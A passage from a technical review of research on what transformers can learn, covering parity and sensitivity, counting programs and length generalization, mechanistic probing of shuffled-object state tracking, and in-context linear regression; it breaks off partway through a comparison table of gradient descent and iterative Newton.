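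Parity is the clearest case of a correct prediction made for the wrong reason. The star-free, AC0 and C-RASP theories predict that parity is hard because none of their models can express it. The networks did fail at parity, but they also failed on their training data. When trained on 65,536 examples of eight-bit strings, they had an accuracy of between 49.7% and 59.1% on those examples, where guessing gives 50%. There are only 256 such strings, so each one appeared an average of 256 times in the training set, and the network processed it about 2,000 times.

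A limit on expressing parity cannot explain this, because on eight bits the one-layer counting method has to handle only nine possible counts. Altabaa and colleagues suspect the sensitivity theory comes closest to the real cause.

The average sensitivity of a function f on n bits is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped, averaged over all inputs x:

as(f) = E_x [ number of positions i where f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped) ]

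Flipping any bit changes the parity of n bits, so parity has an average sensitivity of n. A function of only k of the bits has an average sensitivity of at most k. A flip changes the majority only if the vote is nearly tied, and the average sensitivity of majority grows with the square root of n. With 101 bits, the average sensitivity is 101 for parity and about 8 for majority.

In 2024, Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin connected this quantity to training. As Altabaa and colleagues summarise the argument, a transformer that computes a function sensitive to its input bits must also be sensitive to its own weights. Those weights therefore sit at an isolated, sharp minimum, with the loss rising steeply around them.

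A simple case shows why the two kinds of sensitivity go together. Suppose an attention head averages 100 bits. Strings with fifty 1s and fifty-one 1s average 0.50 and 0.51, and the later layers must give opposite answers for them. For parity, the answer has to alternate with every step of 0.01 from 0 to 1, so if a small change in the weights raises the average by 0.01, every answer is wrong. For majority, the answer has to switch only once, near 0.5, so the same change gives wrong answers only for strings just below the threshold, about 8% of all strings. Many slightly different sets of weights therefore compute majority almost correctly, and gradient descent can reach a good solution gradually.

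Partial progress on parity also doesn't improve accuracy. A network that uses 99 of 100 random bits and ignores the last does no better than guessing, because the missing bit is as likely to reverse the answer as to leave it unchanged. This problem would affect learners of any design, so the failure alone doesn't show that the sharpness of the minimum caused it. Hahn and Rofin's criterion also concerns how sensitivity grows with n, so it is consistent with a failure at eight bits but doesn't specifically predict one.

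Transformers can sometimes learn parity. Liu and colleagues trained an eight-layer network that was almost always right on strings of 100 bits. Their network received the correct parity after every bit, whereas the networks of Altabaa and colleagues received it only at the end. The first few of these labels depend on only a few bits, so they may let a network learn short cases first. The number of training steps may also matter, since the runs that failed had only 2,048.

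Checking whether a graph contains a given edge shows a similar effect. The small transformers could not learn this task when only the final answer was labelled. The researchers then placed the query before the list of edges and labelled each edge by whether it matched. With these changes, the networks solved every size except 128, where the best run reached 87%. The architecture was therefore capable of the task, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the labels from that of moving the query.

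Low sensitivity does not guarantee that training will work. Altabaa and colleagues note that "easy" in the sensitivity theory is only shorthand for "not hard". The parity of two or three bits has an average sensitivity of at most three if the positions are fixed. The networks learned this version, but at sizes of 64 and above, at most one of the 25 runs succeeded. When the input named the positions instead, the task was still "easy" under the theory, but the networks did not learn it. They also failed at long binary additions, where accuracy rose with more data and varied widely between random starts.

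### Programs that count

Unlike predictions from the circuit theories, a C-RASP prediction that a task is "easy" comes with a solution. Every C-RASP program can be compiled into a transformer that works on inputs of any length. At each position, a program holds true-or-false values and whole numbers. It can move information between positions only by counting how many positions so far satisfy a condition, which an attention head can do by giving every position equal weight.

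Majority takes two counts and a comparison. Checking whether brackets of one kind are balanced takes slightly more:

1. Count the opening brackets so far.
2. Count the closing brackets so far.
3. Mark the position if there are more closing brackets than opening ones.
4. Count the marked positions so far.

The string is balanced if the first two counts are equal at the end and no position is marked. This method fails with two kinds of bracket, because "([)]" has the right counts for each kind but the wrong nesting. No C-RASP program can solve the two-bracket task if nesting depth is unlimited, and none can compute parity.

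The same program works at every length, which suggests a connection to length generalization. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang et al., 2025) makes this connection precise. As Altabaa and colleagues describe the result, an idealised learner picks the least complex of all the transformers that are correct up to some length. If a version of C-RASP suited to the network's position encoding can express the task, this learner also succeeds on longer inputs. Gradient descent has no such rule for choosing between solutions, so the theorem can be used to predict the results of real training but doesn't guarantee them.

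The predictions were fairly accurate. For longer inputs, C-RASP's predictions were correct in 13 of 16 cases, the most of any theory that covers all the tasks. The networks stayed accurate on majority up to eight times the longest training input. On brackets of one kind with unlimited nesting, one network of 135 (27 designs with five random starts each) also stayed accurate. It had no position encoding apart from a marker at the start, which suits a method that only counts. But none of the networks generalized when the depth of nesting was limited, although C-RASP can express that task too.

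C-RASP fails most clearly on one-hop lookup. If the text contains "ab" ten times and "ac" ten times before a final "a", the answer is b if "ab" came last and c if "ac" did, but the totals are the same in both cases. Altabaa and colleagues prove that no C-RASP program can do the task. The small transformers learned it, and five of the 27 designs stayed accurate on longer inputs.

Altabaa and colleagues attribute the mismatch to C-RASP's fixed, uniform attention. In an ordinary attention head, the content of the current position can determine where the head attends. For one family of lookup tasks with a size parameter m, they prove that a C-RASP program needs a length of order at least 2^m/m (about 52,000 for m = 20), while a single ordinary attention head needs a width only proportional to m. They also trained transformers with attention fixed to be uniform, and these did much worse on many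 of the tasks.

Six of C-RASP's 16 correct predictions, out of 19, rest on a reason that does not hold for the trained networks, which weakens its score. One is for parity. The other five are "hard" predictions for two-hop and three-hop lookup, the edge task, and the two tasks that combine bits at named positions. These tasks are hard in C-RASP because it lacks lookup based on content. Yet the networks could do such lookup, since they learned one-hop lookup and also learned index at every size. Something else must have caused the five failures, such as difficulty learning to combine several lookups.

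The choice of position encoding had a large effect that none of the theories predicted. Relative encodings worked for one-hop lookup, a fixed pattern of sine waves worked for the index task with a limited range of positions, and only networks without an encoding succeeded on unlimited brackets of one kind. Testing only one encoding could therefore have made generalization on any of these tasks look impossible.

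### Algorithmic capture

Demanding perfect accuracy on longer inputs with no further training may be too strict. As the input grows, attention spreads over more positions, so a network with the right method may still need small adjustments. Davidovich and Ringel therefore define algorithmic capture, which allows a little retraining. For every small error rate δ, a network captures a task if it meets three conditions:

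1. It trains first on a fixed number of examples, with sizes up to some T0.
2. For each larger size T, it may then train on at most C log(T/T0) further examples, where C is a constant.
3. It must then be right on more than a fraction 1 − δ of random inputs of size T.

Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the input size requires the same number of new examples. If going from size 32 to 64 takes 1,000 examples, going from 32 to 1,024 may take 5,000. A network that had to learn the task again at each size would probably need many more. The logarithm is a compromise. A fixed number of new examples proved too strict in practice, and a number that grows as a power of T would make it hard to tell relearning from adjustment.

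The researchers then ask how much computation a captured task can require. They study transformers of unlimited width, which can express essentially any function, so whatever limits them must come from how they learn. In one standard mathematical limit, training such a network is equivalent to comparing the new input X with each of the P training examples:

f(X) = α1 K(X, X1) + … + αP K(X, XP)

Here K measures the similarity of two inputs, and training sets the coefficients α. Estimating one similarity takes a number of random samples proportional to P, which grows only as log T, and each sample requires about T³ operations. The total is T³ times a power of log T, which is less than T^(3+ε) for any ε above zero once T is large. So if a network of this kind captures a task, some method solves the task on nearly all typical inputs within that time.

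Replacing the infinitely wide network with a finite one gives a stronger bound, T^(2+ε). A forward pass then takes time of order T², times factors that depend on the width. This step assumes the gap between the two networks shrinks as P^γ/N, where N is the width and γ is a constant. If so, the width needs to grow only as a power of log T. Davidovich and Ringel prove a related result for one form of training, but acknowledge that nobody has fully examined whether the assumption holds on inputs much larger than those in training. Both bounds also assume a fixed depth and no written reasoning.

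In experiments with size increases of up to about 300 times, transformers captured one-hop lookup and sorting. On average, they also captured the search for a three-token string, though the effort needed to adjust individual networks was irregular.

The transformers did not capture three of the tasks, and the bound can explain only the failure on context-free parsing. On the other two, shortest paths and minimum cuts (the set of edges with the lowest total weight whose removal separates two points of a graph), the number of extra examples rose faster and faster as the graphs grew. Networks with 40 layers failed in the same way, so lack of depth is an unlikely cause. Davidovich and Ringel say explaining these results will take a tighter bound. They conjecture that training favours fairly simple functions that depend on few parts of the input, which would exclude many tasks that take little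 computation.

The bound doesn't explain some of the networks' failures, such as their failure to learn shortest paths. Whatever caused those failures may also have stopped the networks from learning to parse, so the parsing failure is weaker evidence for the bound. The prediction for parsing is also based on the speed of known methods, since nobody has proved that every parser needs more than about T² steps.

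### Loss against simplicity

Another approach is to list the strategies a network might learn and ask which training will favour. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to in-context learning, where a network adapts its predictions to the examples in its input without changing its weights.

One of their three settings uses urns, each with its own mixture of coloured balls. The network reads a series of draws from one urn and predicts the next colour. During training, the urn always comes from a fixed set of D urns. A network could memorise these urns, work out which ones best fit the draws so far, and predict from them. It could instead use only the colour counts from the draws, adding one to each so that no colour has zero probability. With eight colours and four red balls in ten draws, this gives red a probability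 of 5/18. The memorising strategy predicts better on the training urns, but the counting strategy also works on new ones.

The other two settings are linear regression and a classification task, each with a memorising and a generalising strategy of the same kind. In all three, the trained transformers mostly behaved like one of the two strategies or a mixture of them. The researchers predict the mixture by treating training as the gradual accumulation of evidence. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of memorising are:

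η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK^β

ΔL is how much lower the average loss on the training data is with memorising than with the other strategy. The second term is the complexity of memorising minus that of the other strategy, with each complexity first raised to the power β. The exponent 1 − α is below one, so evidence grows more slowly than the number of steps. The predicted output is a weighted average of the two strategies' outputs, with weights that depend on η.

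Complexity here means the length of the shortest program that carries out the strategy. No procedure can compute this length exactly, so the researchers compress the strategy's code and data with four standard programs and take the smallest result. The memorising strategy must include a table of every urn, so its complexity grows with D, while the counting strategy's doesn't.

The formula accounts for two known effects. A network trained on many tasks tends to generalise, because memorising them is complex. A network trained on fewer tasks may generalise at first and then begin to memorise, because the evidence term eventually outgrows the complexity term. The switch should come when the two terms are equal, and the number of training steps needed to reach it should grow faster than the number of tasks. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity term would make the switch take four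 times as many steps.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only α, β and γ, using 80% of the combinations of training time and task diversity. In linear regression, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions, averaged over network widths and input sizes. The fit was similarly close in the other two settings. This result is much more precise than the counts of "easy" and "hard" tasks, and it required no access to the weights. However, the researchers chose the two candidate strategies in advance, and the formula does not apply at the very start of training, when the network follows neither.

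The complexity measure is the weakest part. A compressed Python program does not reflect which operations are easy for a transformer, which Wurgaft and colleagues call a crucial limitation. The exponent β partly makes up for this, but it has to be fitted, and it fell as the feedforward networks became wider, so the penalty for a strategy's complexity depends on the network as well as on the program. The formula was also less accurate in very long training runs, where the last two switches to memorising came later than it predicted. The researchers attribute this to how they lowered the learning rate, not to the complexity measure.

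Parity shows that a task with a short program can still be hard for a transformer to learn. Programs for parity and majority both add up the bits. The parity program then takes the remainder after division by two, while the majority program compares the total with half the length, so the two are about equally short. Yet in the experiments of Altabaa and colleagues, the same architecture learned majority at every size tested and could not learn parity on eight bits. Average sensitivity distinguishes the two tasks better than program length does, because it is higher for parity.

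The formula also predicts only a network's outputs, not how the network computes them. In linear regression, the generalising strategy is ridge regression, a standard way of fitting a line that penalises large coefficients. A network could carry it out by solving the equations directly or by improving an estimate step by step.

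## A mechanistic test on tracking shuffled objects

Networks with the same outputs may compute them in different ways, so Li and colleagues examined the activations of transformers trained to track either three or five shuffled objects. A transformer can track three objects in constant depth, but it cannot track five in constant depth if TC0 differs from NC1. If this difference in required depth determined which algorithm a network learns, the activations should give evidence of different algorithms for the two tasks.

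### Four candidate algorithms

The researchers wrote each candidate algorithm as a rule for what every position holds after each layer. Let a_t be the t-th shuffle, s_t the product of the first t shuffles, and h(t, l) what position t holds after layer l. At the start, h(t, 0) = a_t, and by the last layer, position t must hold s_t.

In the sequential algorithm, position t keeps a_t until layer t − 1. In that layer it reads s_(t−1) from the position on its left and combines it with a_t to get s_t. Each layer therefore completes one more position.

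In the parallel algorithm, every position obtains s_t after the same fixed number of layers, no matter how large t is. The two-count method does this for three objects.

In the associative algorithm, each position combines its product with one further to the left:

h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l − 1) · h(t, l − 1)

The two products cover neighbouring stretches, so the number of shuffles a position covers doubles with each layer. If no position is that far to the left, position t already has s_t and keeps it.

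The parity-associative algorithm finds the answer in two parts. The first is parity, which is whether a reordering takes an even or an odd number of swaps. s_t is odd exactly when an odd number of the first t shuffles are odd, so a network can find its parity by counting the odd shuffles, which takes only a few layers for any number of objects. Knowing the parity halves the number of possible orders, from six to three for three objects and from 120 to 60 for five. The network then finds the remaining information, the "parity complement", by an associative scan. Li and colleagues know of no earlier proposal for this algorithm, and they deliberately leave open how a network combines two complements.

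Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that a transformer needs at least two layers to compute parity and that two are enough. The one-layer method described earlier avoids this limit by using a feedforward network that grows with the input.

### Eight shuffles, layer by layer

A short series of moves shows how the associative rule works and what evidence it should leave. Let X swap the objects in places 1 and 2, Y swap those in places 2 and 3, and Z swap those in places 1 and 3. Let R move the object in place 1 to place 2, the one in place 2 to place 3, and the one in place 3 to place 1, and let L do the reverse. The input is X, Y, Z, R, Y, X, L, Z.

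| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Positions finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | X | Y | Z | R | Y | X | L | Z | 1 |
| After layer 1 | X | L | L | Y | Z | R | Y | Y | 1–2 |
| After layer 2 | X | L | Y | X | Y | X | R | Z | 1–4 |
| After layer 3 | X | L | Y | X | L | Z | X | R | 1–8 |

In layer 1, position 8 reads L from position 7 and combines it with its own Z to get Y, the product of shuffles 7 and 8. In layer 2, it reads R, the product of shuffles 5 and 6, from position 6 and gets Z for shuffles 5 to 8. In layer 3, it reads X, the product of shuffles 1 to 4, from position 4 and gets R for all eight shuffles, which turns ABC into CAB. Combining the shuffles one at a time from left to right gives the same answer but takes seven layers.

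The last column of the table gives the probing signature. A probe for the current state should succeed at one position on the input, then at two, four and eight positions.

The patching signature follows from the route that information takes to position 8. If the first shuffle is changed, the change reaches the answer through position 2 after layer 1 and position 4 after layer 2. Li and colleagues use prefix patching, which restores every position from the start of the sequence up to a chosen point. The shortest prefix that brings back the original answer is position 1 at the input, positions 1–2 after layer 1, positions 1–4 after layer 2, or all eight positions after layer 3.

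A parity-associative network would also count the swaps. Six of the eight shuffles are swaps, so the result has even parity and is R, L or no change. Once every position holds its parity, restoring the early positions can no longer correct the parity at position 8. The patching signature therefore depends on whether changing the first shuffle changes the parity of the final order.

| Algorithm | Where a state probe succeeds after layer l | Where a parity probe succeeds | Positions to restore after layer l |
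|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | First l + 1 positions | As for the state, or nowhere | First l + 1 |
| Parallel | Everywhere, from some fixed layer on | Everywhere, from some fixed layer on | Only the first, until that layer; then all |
| Associative | First 2^l positions | As for the state, or nowhere | First 2^l |
| Parity-associative | First 2^l positions | Everywhere, after a few layers | First 2^l if the parities match; otherwise all, once the network has computed parity |

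A parity probe may fail at every layer of a sequential or associative network because the network can represent the objects' order in a way that doesn't let a linear classifier recover parity.

### Design of the experiment

For each task, the researchers generated a million different sequences of 100 shuffles and used 90% of them for training. The network had to give the current order after every shuffle, so each sequence supplied 100 labels. Most of the detailed analysis used Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model already trained on ordinary text. The researchers also trained other sizes of Pythia and GPT-2, some from pretrained weights and some from random ones, with up to 12 orderings of the data.

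In the patching experiments, they first measured how strongly the network favoured the original answer over the altered one:

D = log p(original answer) − log p(altered answer)

The effect of a patch is (D_patched − D_altered) / (D_original − D_altered). If D is 8 on the original sequence, −8 on the altered sequence and 0 after patching, the effect is 0.5, meaning the patch reversed half of the network's shift away from the original answer.

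Besides patching, they used linear probes for the state and its parity, measured accuracy at different lengths, and checked where the attention heads attended.

### Two mechanisms

Some of the trained networks matched the signature of the associative algorithm, and the others matched that of the parity-associative algorithm. Both kinds appeared with three objects and with five, and sometimes networks that differed only in the order of their training data matched different signatures. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential algorithm or the fully parallel one.

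In both groups, the number of positions that had to be restored grew roughly exponentially with depth. The groups differed when pairs of sequences were split by whether their final orders had the same parity. Associative networks showed the exponential pattern in both cases, but parity-associative networks showed it only when the parities matched. When the parities differed, their pattern looked mostly parallel, and they seemed to determine the parity around layers 3 to 5. Restoring an early part of the sequence after those layers led the network to predict an order with the wrong parity. This is good evidence that the network computes parity separately and uses it, because the intervention changed one part of the answer and left the other intact.

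Probing divided the networks the same way, and every network with associative probing results also had associative patching results. In the parity-associative networks for three objects, the probe assigned the correct order a probability of about one third from around the second layer, as expected if the network encoded only the parity. In the associative networks, a probe could recover parity only at the last layer or not at all.

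Attention patterns also differed between parity-associative and associative networks. The researchers scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd shuffles than to even ones. With three objects, the highest score was 90.1% in a parity-associative network and 3.3% in an associative one; with five, the scores were 83.6% and 5.9%. The strongest attention links in associative networks formed a tree, with later layers linking positions further apart. The tree had redundant and crossing links, and Li and colleagues suspect it was several trees overlaid.

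Both types of network were accurate on sequences up to about the training length of 100, then failed abruptly. In associative networks, accuracy fell below 98% at the same length for the full order and for its parity. In parity-associative networks, parity stayed above 98% on longer sequences than the full order did, which again suggests that these networks compute the two separately. Associative networks generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative networks.

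### What the network stores besides parity

In parity-associative networks trained on three objects, the activations for the six final orders formed a triangular prism. One direction represented parity. In the plane perpendicular to it, the orders formed three pairs, each with one even and one odd order. Different networks paired the orders differently.

With three objects, there are only six ways to pair every even order with an odd one. Each pairing corresponds to knowing either where a particular object is or which object is in a particular place. For example, if C is in place 3, the order is ABC or BAC, and parity determines which. So the pairings varied, but each gives the complement a simple meaning. With five objects, the geometry was less clean, but the clusters mostly reflected the position of one object.

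This also suggests why the scan might be hard to learn in this form. Suppose one stretch of shuffles leaves C in place 2, and the network has computed only where the next stretch sends an object from place 3. To find where C goes, it also needs the parity of the next stretch. But it has stored the parity of the whole sequence up to each position, so it would have to compare the values at the two ends of the stretch. Li and colleagues describe the learned scan as brittle and suggest that it may depend on heuristics or memorization.

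### What determines the mechanism

The two types differed from early in training. Associative networks improved on the parity and the full order together, while parity-associative networks learned the parity over all 100 positions before they learned the order. Li and colleagues could therefore classify networks by their accuracy at different lengths after 10,000 training steps. They used this quicker test, rather than patching every network, to count how often each mechanism appeared.

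Model size had little effect on which mechanism a model learned. GPT-2 models split roughly evenly between the two mechanisms, whether or not they were pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative mechanism if pretrained and the parity-associative mechanism if trained from scratch.

The researchers could also steer the outcome with a preliminary task:

| Preliminary task | Effect on the mechanism |
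|---|---|
| Predicting the parity of the final order | Parity-associative, even in pretrained Pythia models |
| Predicting the next shuffle in text with recurring "topics" | Associative in every network trained from scratch |
| Predicting the next shuffle in random sequences | No change |

Each topic made some shuffles more likely than others, so the network could use earlier shuffles to predict later ones. A second set of topics also favoured the associative algorithm, though it is unclear why this task does so. Starting with short sequences and lengthening them had no obvious effect. Of five GPT-2 models trained this way, two learned the associative algorithm and three learned the parity-associative one.

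These experiments are the strongest evidence that a task's complexity does not determine the algorithm a network implements. The mechanism changed with the preliminary training even though the final task and the architecture stayed the same.

A result about simpler networks may help explain why some networks learn parity first. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) proved that two-layer networks without attention, trained from very small initial weights, learn a group's structure one component at a time. The order depends on how the inputs are encoded as vectors. Parity is a component of both S3 and S5, so under this theory two networks could learn it at different stages because they represent the shuffles differently. But the proof doesn't cover transformers, and the networks it covers need a width that grows exponentially with the number of shuffles.

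Training also leads to more than one method on other tasks. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports this for sorting and cites work on counting and addition in which the outcome varied substantially between random starts.

### What the depth argument got right

The depth argument correctly ruled out the sequential algorithm. At one composition per layer, a 12-layer network could finish only the first 13 positions, but the trained networks were accurate on nearly all 100. This accuracy also rules out a scan that takes two layers per round in these networks, since 12 layers would then cover only 64 shuffles. The patching results are consistent with ruling out the sequential algorithm, because the relevant stretch of positions grew exponentially with depth rather than by one position per layer.

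By contrast, the difference in complexity between three and five objects predicted nothing about these networks. This is consistent with the theorem and the conjecture. Twelve layers are enough to scan 100 shuffles in either task, so the asymptotic bound gives no reason to expect different algorithms at this length.

The result is evidence against assuming that a network will use the shallowest algorithm available. With three objects, a network that has computed the parity at every position has already done the first of the two counts in the constant-depth method. The parity-associative networks then used a scan instead of the second count. Both counts require a feedforward network that computes remainders, so it is unclear why training produced only the first.

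Shallower networks would be a better test of whether the lower complexity of S3 matters. Liu and colleagues trained a five-layer network that tracked three objects perfectly through 100 shuffles, but combining pairs of adjacent stretches at each layer would cover only 32 shuffles in five layers. The network may have counted, or it may have combined three stretches at each layer, which would cover 243 shuffles. Prefix patching could help distinguish these explanations.

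Depth also did not set the length at which the networks failed. A general scan in 12 layers should have kept working far beyond 100 shuffles, but the networks failed abruptly soon after the training length. This suggests that their way of combining stretches depended on the positions or lengths they had seen. "Associative" therefore describes how information moved through the networks on familiar lengths more than it describes whether they had learned a general rule for composition.

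Li and colleagues treat their signatures as necessary but not sufficient. They too expect the real mechanism to be complex and to depend on input features that none of the four descriptions includes. For example, a network could combine stretches in a tree, use different rules at different positions, and still produce the associative signature.

### One procedure or one for each length

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, found behavioural evidence that transformers do learn separate solutions for different lengths. They measured the smallest training set that let a network learn state tracking at each length alone, and the smallest that let it learn all the lengths together. Their sharing factor is

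κ = (N_2 + N_3 + … + N_L) / N_joint

where N_n is the number of examples needed for length n alone. Suppose the nine lengths from 2 to 10 take 1,000 examples each, but a network can learn them together from 3,000. Then κ is 3, because examples of one length helped with the others.

For addition modulo 5, the sharing factor of six-layer transformers was close to or below 1 in every training format. When the networks wrote out the intermediate sums after reading the input, the factor was 0.28, so learning the lengths together took more than three times as many examples as learning them separately. The pattern was the same for tracking five shuffled objects. Recurrent networks had factors well above 1 in the formats that suited them.

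With up to 20 numbers to add and the correct running sum given after each, transformers needed about two million training sequences and an LSTM needed 80. On sequences twice as long as any in training, the transformers' accuracy was close to chance, while the LSTM's was perfect in this setting.

The comparison with Li and colleagues' networks is imperfect because those networks were trained only on sequences of one length. When Ebrahimi and colleagues fixed the length at 20, the transformers needed only about 9,200 sequences. Each of these sequences also supplied the answer for every shorter prefix, so in this format training on one length is not really separate from training on the others. The experiment gives reason to doubt that a transformer's scan is one reusable procedure, but it did not examine activations and doesn't show what the procedure is.

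### Tracking named objects in text

It is also unclear whether language models use a scan outside these artificial tasks. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave pretrained models a description of seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", and then asked what one box contained.

In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last position predicted whether an object was in the queried box with close to 90% accuracy, where chance is about 50%. Probes for the location of every object scored below 30%, where chance is about 12%, so the model did not seem to keep a complete record of the boxes as it read. These accuracies cover only objects mentioned in the text. If the model applied the instructions one at a time across its layers, the earlier contents of the queried box should become readable in earlier layers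 than the final contents, but they did not. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel once it reaches the query.

They contrast this with the composition that Li and colleagues observed, and suspect that the explicit names explain the difference. The structure of the task supports this, since each instruction names the object and the box, so the last instruction to mention the apple determines where it is. A network can look up that instruction without composing anything. An instruction to swap the contents of two boxes, by contrast, would affect objects it doesn't name.

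The models did not implement this lookup reliably. To remove an object, they attached a tag that lowered the object's score everywhere, not only for the box it was removed from. The tag could cause an error if, for example, a later instruction put the object into another box. Tang and colleagues used the mechanism to predict several kinds of failure, confirmed them in the models' answers, and partly corrected the problem by cancelling the tag.

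*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) reports similar evidence from programs that assign values to variables. The best probe recovered only 30.87% of the variables' values and 8.90% of complete program states. Interventions on the activations suggested that the network followed the variables relevant to the question without keeping a record of all of them. A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, but in both cases the interventions also point to selective retrieval.

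### Learning to track state from code

Li and colleagues gave their networks the correct order after every shuffle, information that ordinary text and code rarely include. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned the shuffling task into Python sessions in which commands rearrange variables and occasional print statements reveal some of their values. The networks learned by predicting the next token, as language models do.

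A pretrained transformer, Qwen3-0.6B, learned to follow swaps of two variables when reveals were frequent, but its accuracy fell quickly as reveals became sparser. It did not learn the task when each command could rearrange all five variables. The researchers then trained three models of 280 million parameters from scratch on 15,000 sessions of 8 to 64 commands. The transformer failed to learn the task, as did a version of DeltaNet (the linear recurrent model from the recall experiments) whose updates had no negative eigenvalues. With all five random starts, a version of DeltaNet that allowed negative eigenvalues learned the task and still worked on longer sessions.

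This small change matters because of how DeltaNet updates its state. At each token the model multiplies its state by I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, k is a unit vector and β is a number. Suppose k is (1, −1)/√2. The update then swaps the two entries of the state when β = 2, but replaces both with their average when β = 1, so their order is lost. The restricted version keeps β at or below 1, so it cannot perform the swap in one update.

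The trained model used this operation. In layer 12, one head set β close to 2 for most tokens, and its keys occupied far fewer dimensions than those of any other head. When Siems and colleagues reduced the range of β for one head at a time, the model's accuracy fell only when they did so for this head. The intervention targets the operation that the theory requires, so it supports the proposed mechanism more directly than a successful probe would.

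Even here, "sequential" needs a careful definition. The update rule processes tokens from left to right, but hardware can also multiply the matrices in pairs, so the same trained weights can run in many sequential steps or few.

The transformer's failure is not evidence of the depth bound, because a scan of 64 commands needs only six rounds, and 12-layer transformers learned to track 100 shuffles in Li and colleagues' experiment. Those transformers trained on 900,000 sequences, with a label after every shuffle. Sparse labels, less data or having to read code could each explain why this transformer failed where theirs succeeded.

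Results from StateBench also suggest caution about the recurrent model's success. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that Gated DeltaNet models learned general finite problems at the training lengths. Models with negative eigenvalues stayed accurate up to roughly ten times those lengths, while models without them began to fail as soon as inputs exceeded the training lengths. The paper also measured how sensitive real Python functions are to changes in their variables and found peaks at very low and very high sensitivity. Some code therefore requires little more than remembering recent assignments, while other code may need the kind of tracking that shuffles represent.

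In real code, an observer also can't always see what happened. Suppose a program swaps two variables with probability one half and then prints one of them. Before the print statement, the observer must consider both orders equally likely. The printed value rules out one order, so the observer sets that order's probability to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one.

A linear recurrent model can set entries to zero, but it cannot rescale its state at every step. In this example, each exchange followed by a reveal halves the remaining total. After 150 repetitions, the total is smaller than any positive number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent. Siems and colleagues prove that some sequences cause this exponential decay in the natural linear representation of the probabilities. A nonlinear recurrent network can avoid the decay by rescaling after each update. The linear model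 may therefore be a poor choice when some actions are hidden, even though it tracks known shuffles well.

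## Which method transformers use for linear regression in the prompt

A network's depth can also help distinguish between methods that approach a numerical answer gradually, because some need far more steps than others to reach the same accuracy. The best-studied case is linear regression. The prompt contains example pairs (x, y), where x is a list of d numbers and y is a weighted sum of them, w·x. The weights w are the same within a prompt but differ between prompts. The network is then given a new x and must predict its y in one forward pass.

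The standard solution is least squares, ŵ = S⁻¹Xᵀy, where X has one example per row, y lists the labels and S = XᵀX. Without noise, d random examples are enough to recover w exactly. Wurgaft and colleagues found that trained transformers often give nearly the same answers as ridge regression, a variant of least squares. However, many procedures lead to those answers.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

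In 2022, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues showed that a transformer can run gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. At about the same time, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues argued that trained transformers do this, taking one step per layer. Because this is in-context learning, the steps change only an estimate of w in the activations, not the transformer's own weights.

Starting from ŵ = 0, the first step gives ŵ = c(y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ), where c is the step size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is one of several works that describe how attention can compute this sum, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is a convenient reference for the construction. The prediction for a query q is

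c[y₁(x₁·q) + … + yₙ(xₙ·q)]

A linear attention head, which has no softmax, can compute this directly. Each example's score is x·q, and its value is the label y.

Suppose w is (2, 3), the examples are (1, 0) with label 2 and (1, 1) with label 5, and the query is (1, 0). Both scores are 1, so with c = ½ the first layer predicts 3.5. The right answer is 2, and the prediction is too high because the two inputs overlap and the network counts their shared part twice. For the second step, the network replaces each label with the label minus its current prediction, which is −1.5 for the first example and −1 for the second. The next layer adds ½(−1.5 − 1), bringing the prediction to 2.25.

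Training does lead towards this method when the network has only one layer. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that one layer of linear attention reaches its lowest possible training loss by implementing a single step of preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix suited to the data. For L layers, they proved only that some of the points where the loss is flat correspond to L such steps, so training might end up elsewhere.

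Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, proved a similar result for a one-layer network that has to output w itself. The best it can do is one step of gradient descent with c = 1/(n + d + 1). With 40 examples and 20 weights, this leaves on average 21/61, or 34%, of the squared error in w, whereas least squares would leave none. The same layer can recover w almost exactly if it writes down intermediate estimates. But Huang and colleagues trained it on gradient descent's estimates, so the result doesn't show that a network trained only on answers would learn multi-step gradient descent.

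A single linear layer can compute little besides weighted sums of products, so it has few alternatives to a gradient step. Standard transformers have more layers, softmax attention and feedforward networks. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) therefore calls it unclear whether conclusions from the simplified models apply to standard transformers.

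### Counting the steps

Gradient descent is a first-order method, which uses only the slope of the error. A second-order method also uses the curvature, which in this task is S. The difference matters most when the examples cover some directions much better than others. The condition number κ, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue of S to the smallest, measures this imbalance. The direction with the most curvature limits the step size of gradient descent, so each step removes only about 1/κ of the error in the direction with the least curvature.

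Iterative Newton is a second-order method that approximates the inverse of S without any division. For a single number s, it repeatedly replaces a guess m with 2m − sm², and the matrix version works the same way. If s is 4 and the first guess is 0.1, the next guesses are 0.16, 0.2176, 0.2458 and 0.2499, approaching the exact inverse, 0.25. Each step squares the relative error, which falls from 60% to 36%, 13%, 1.7% and 0.03%.

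| | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
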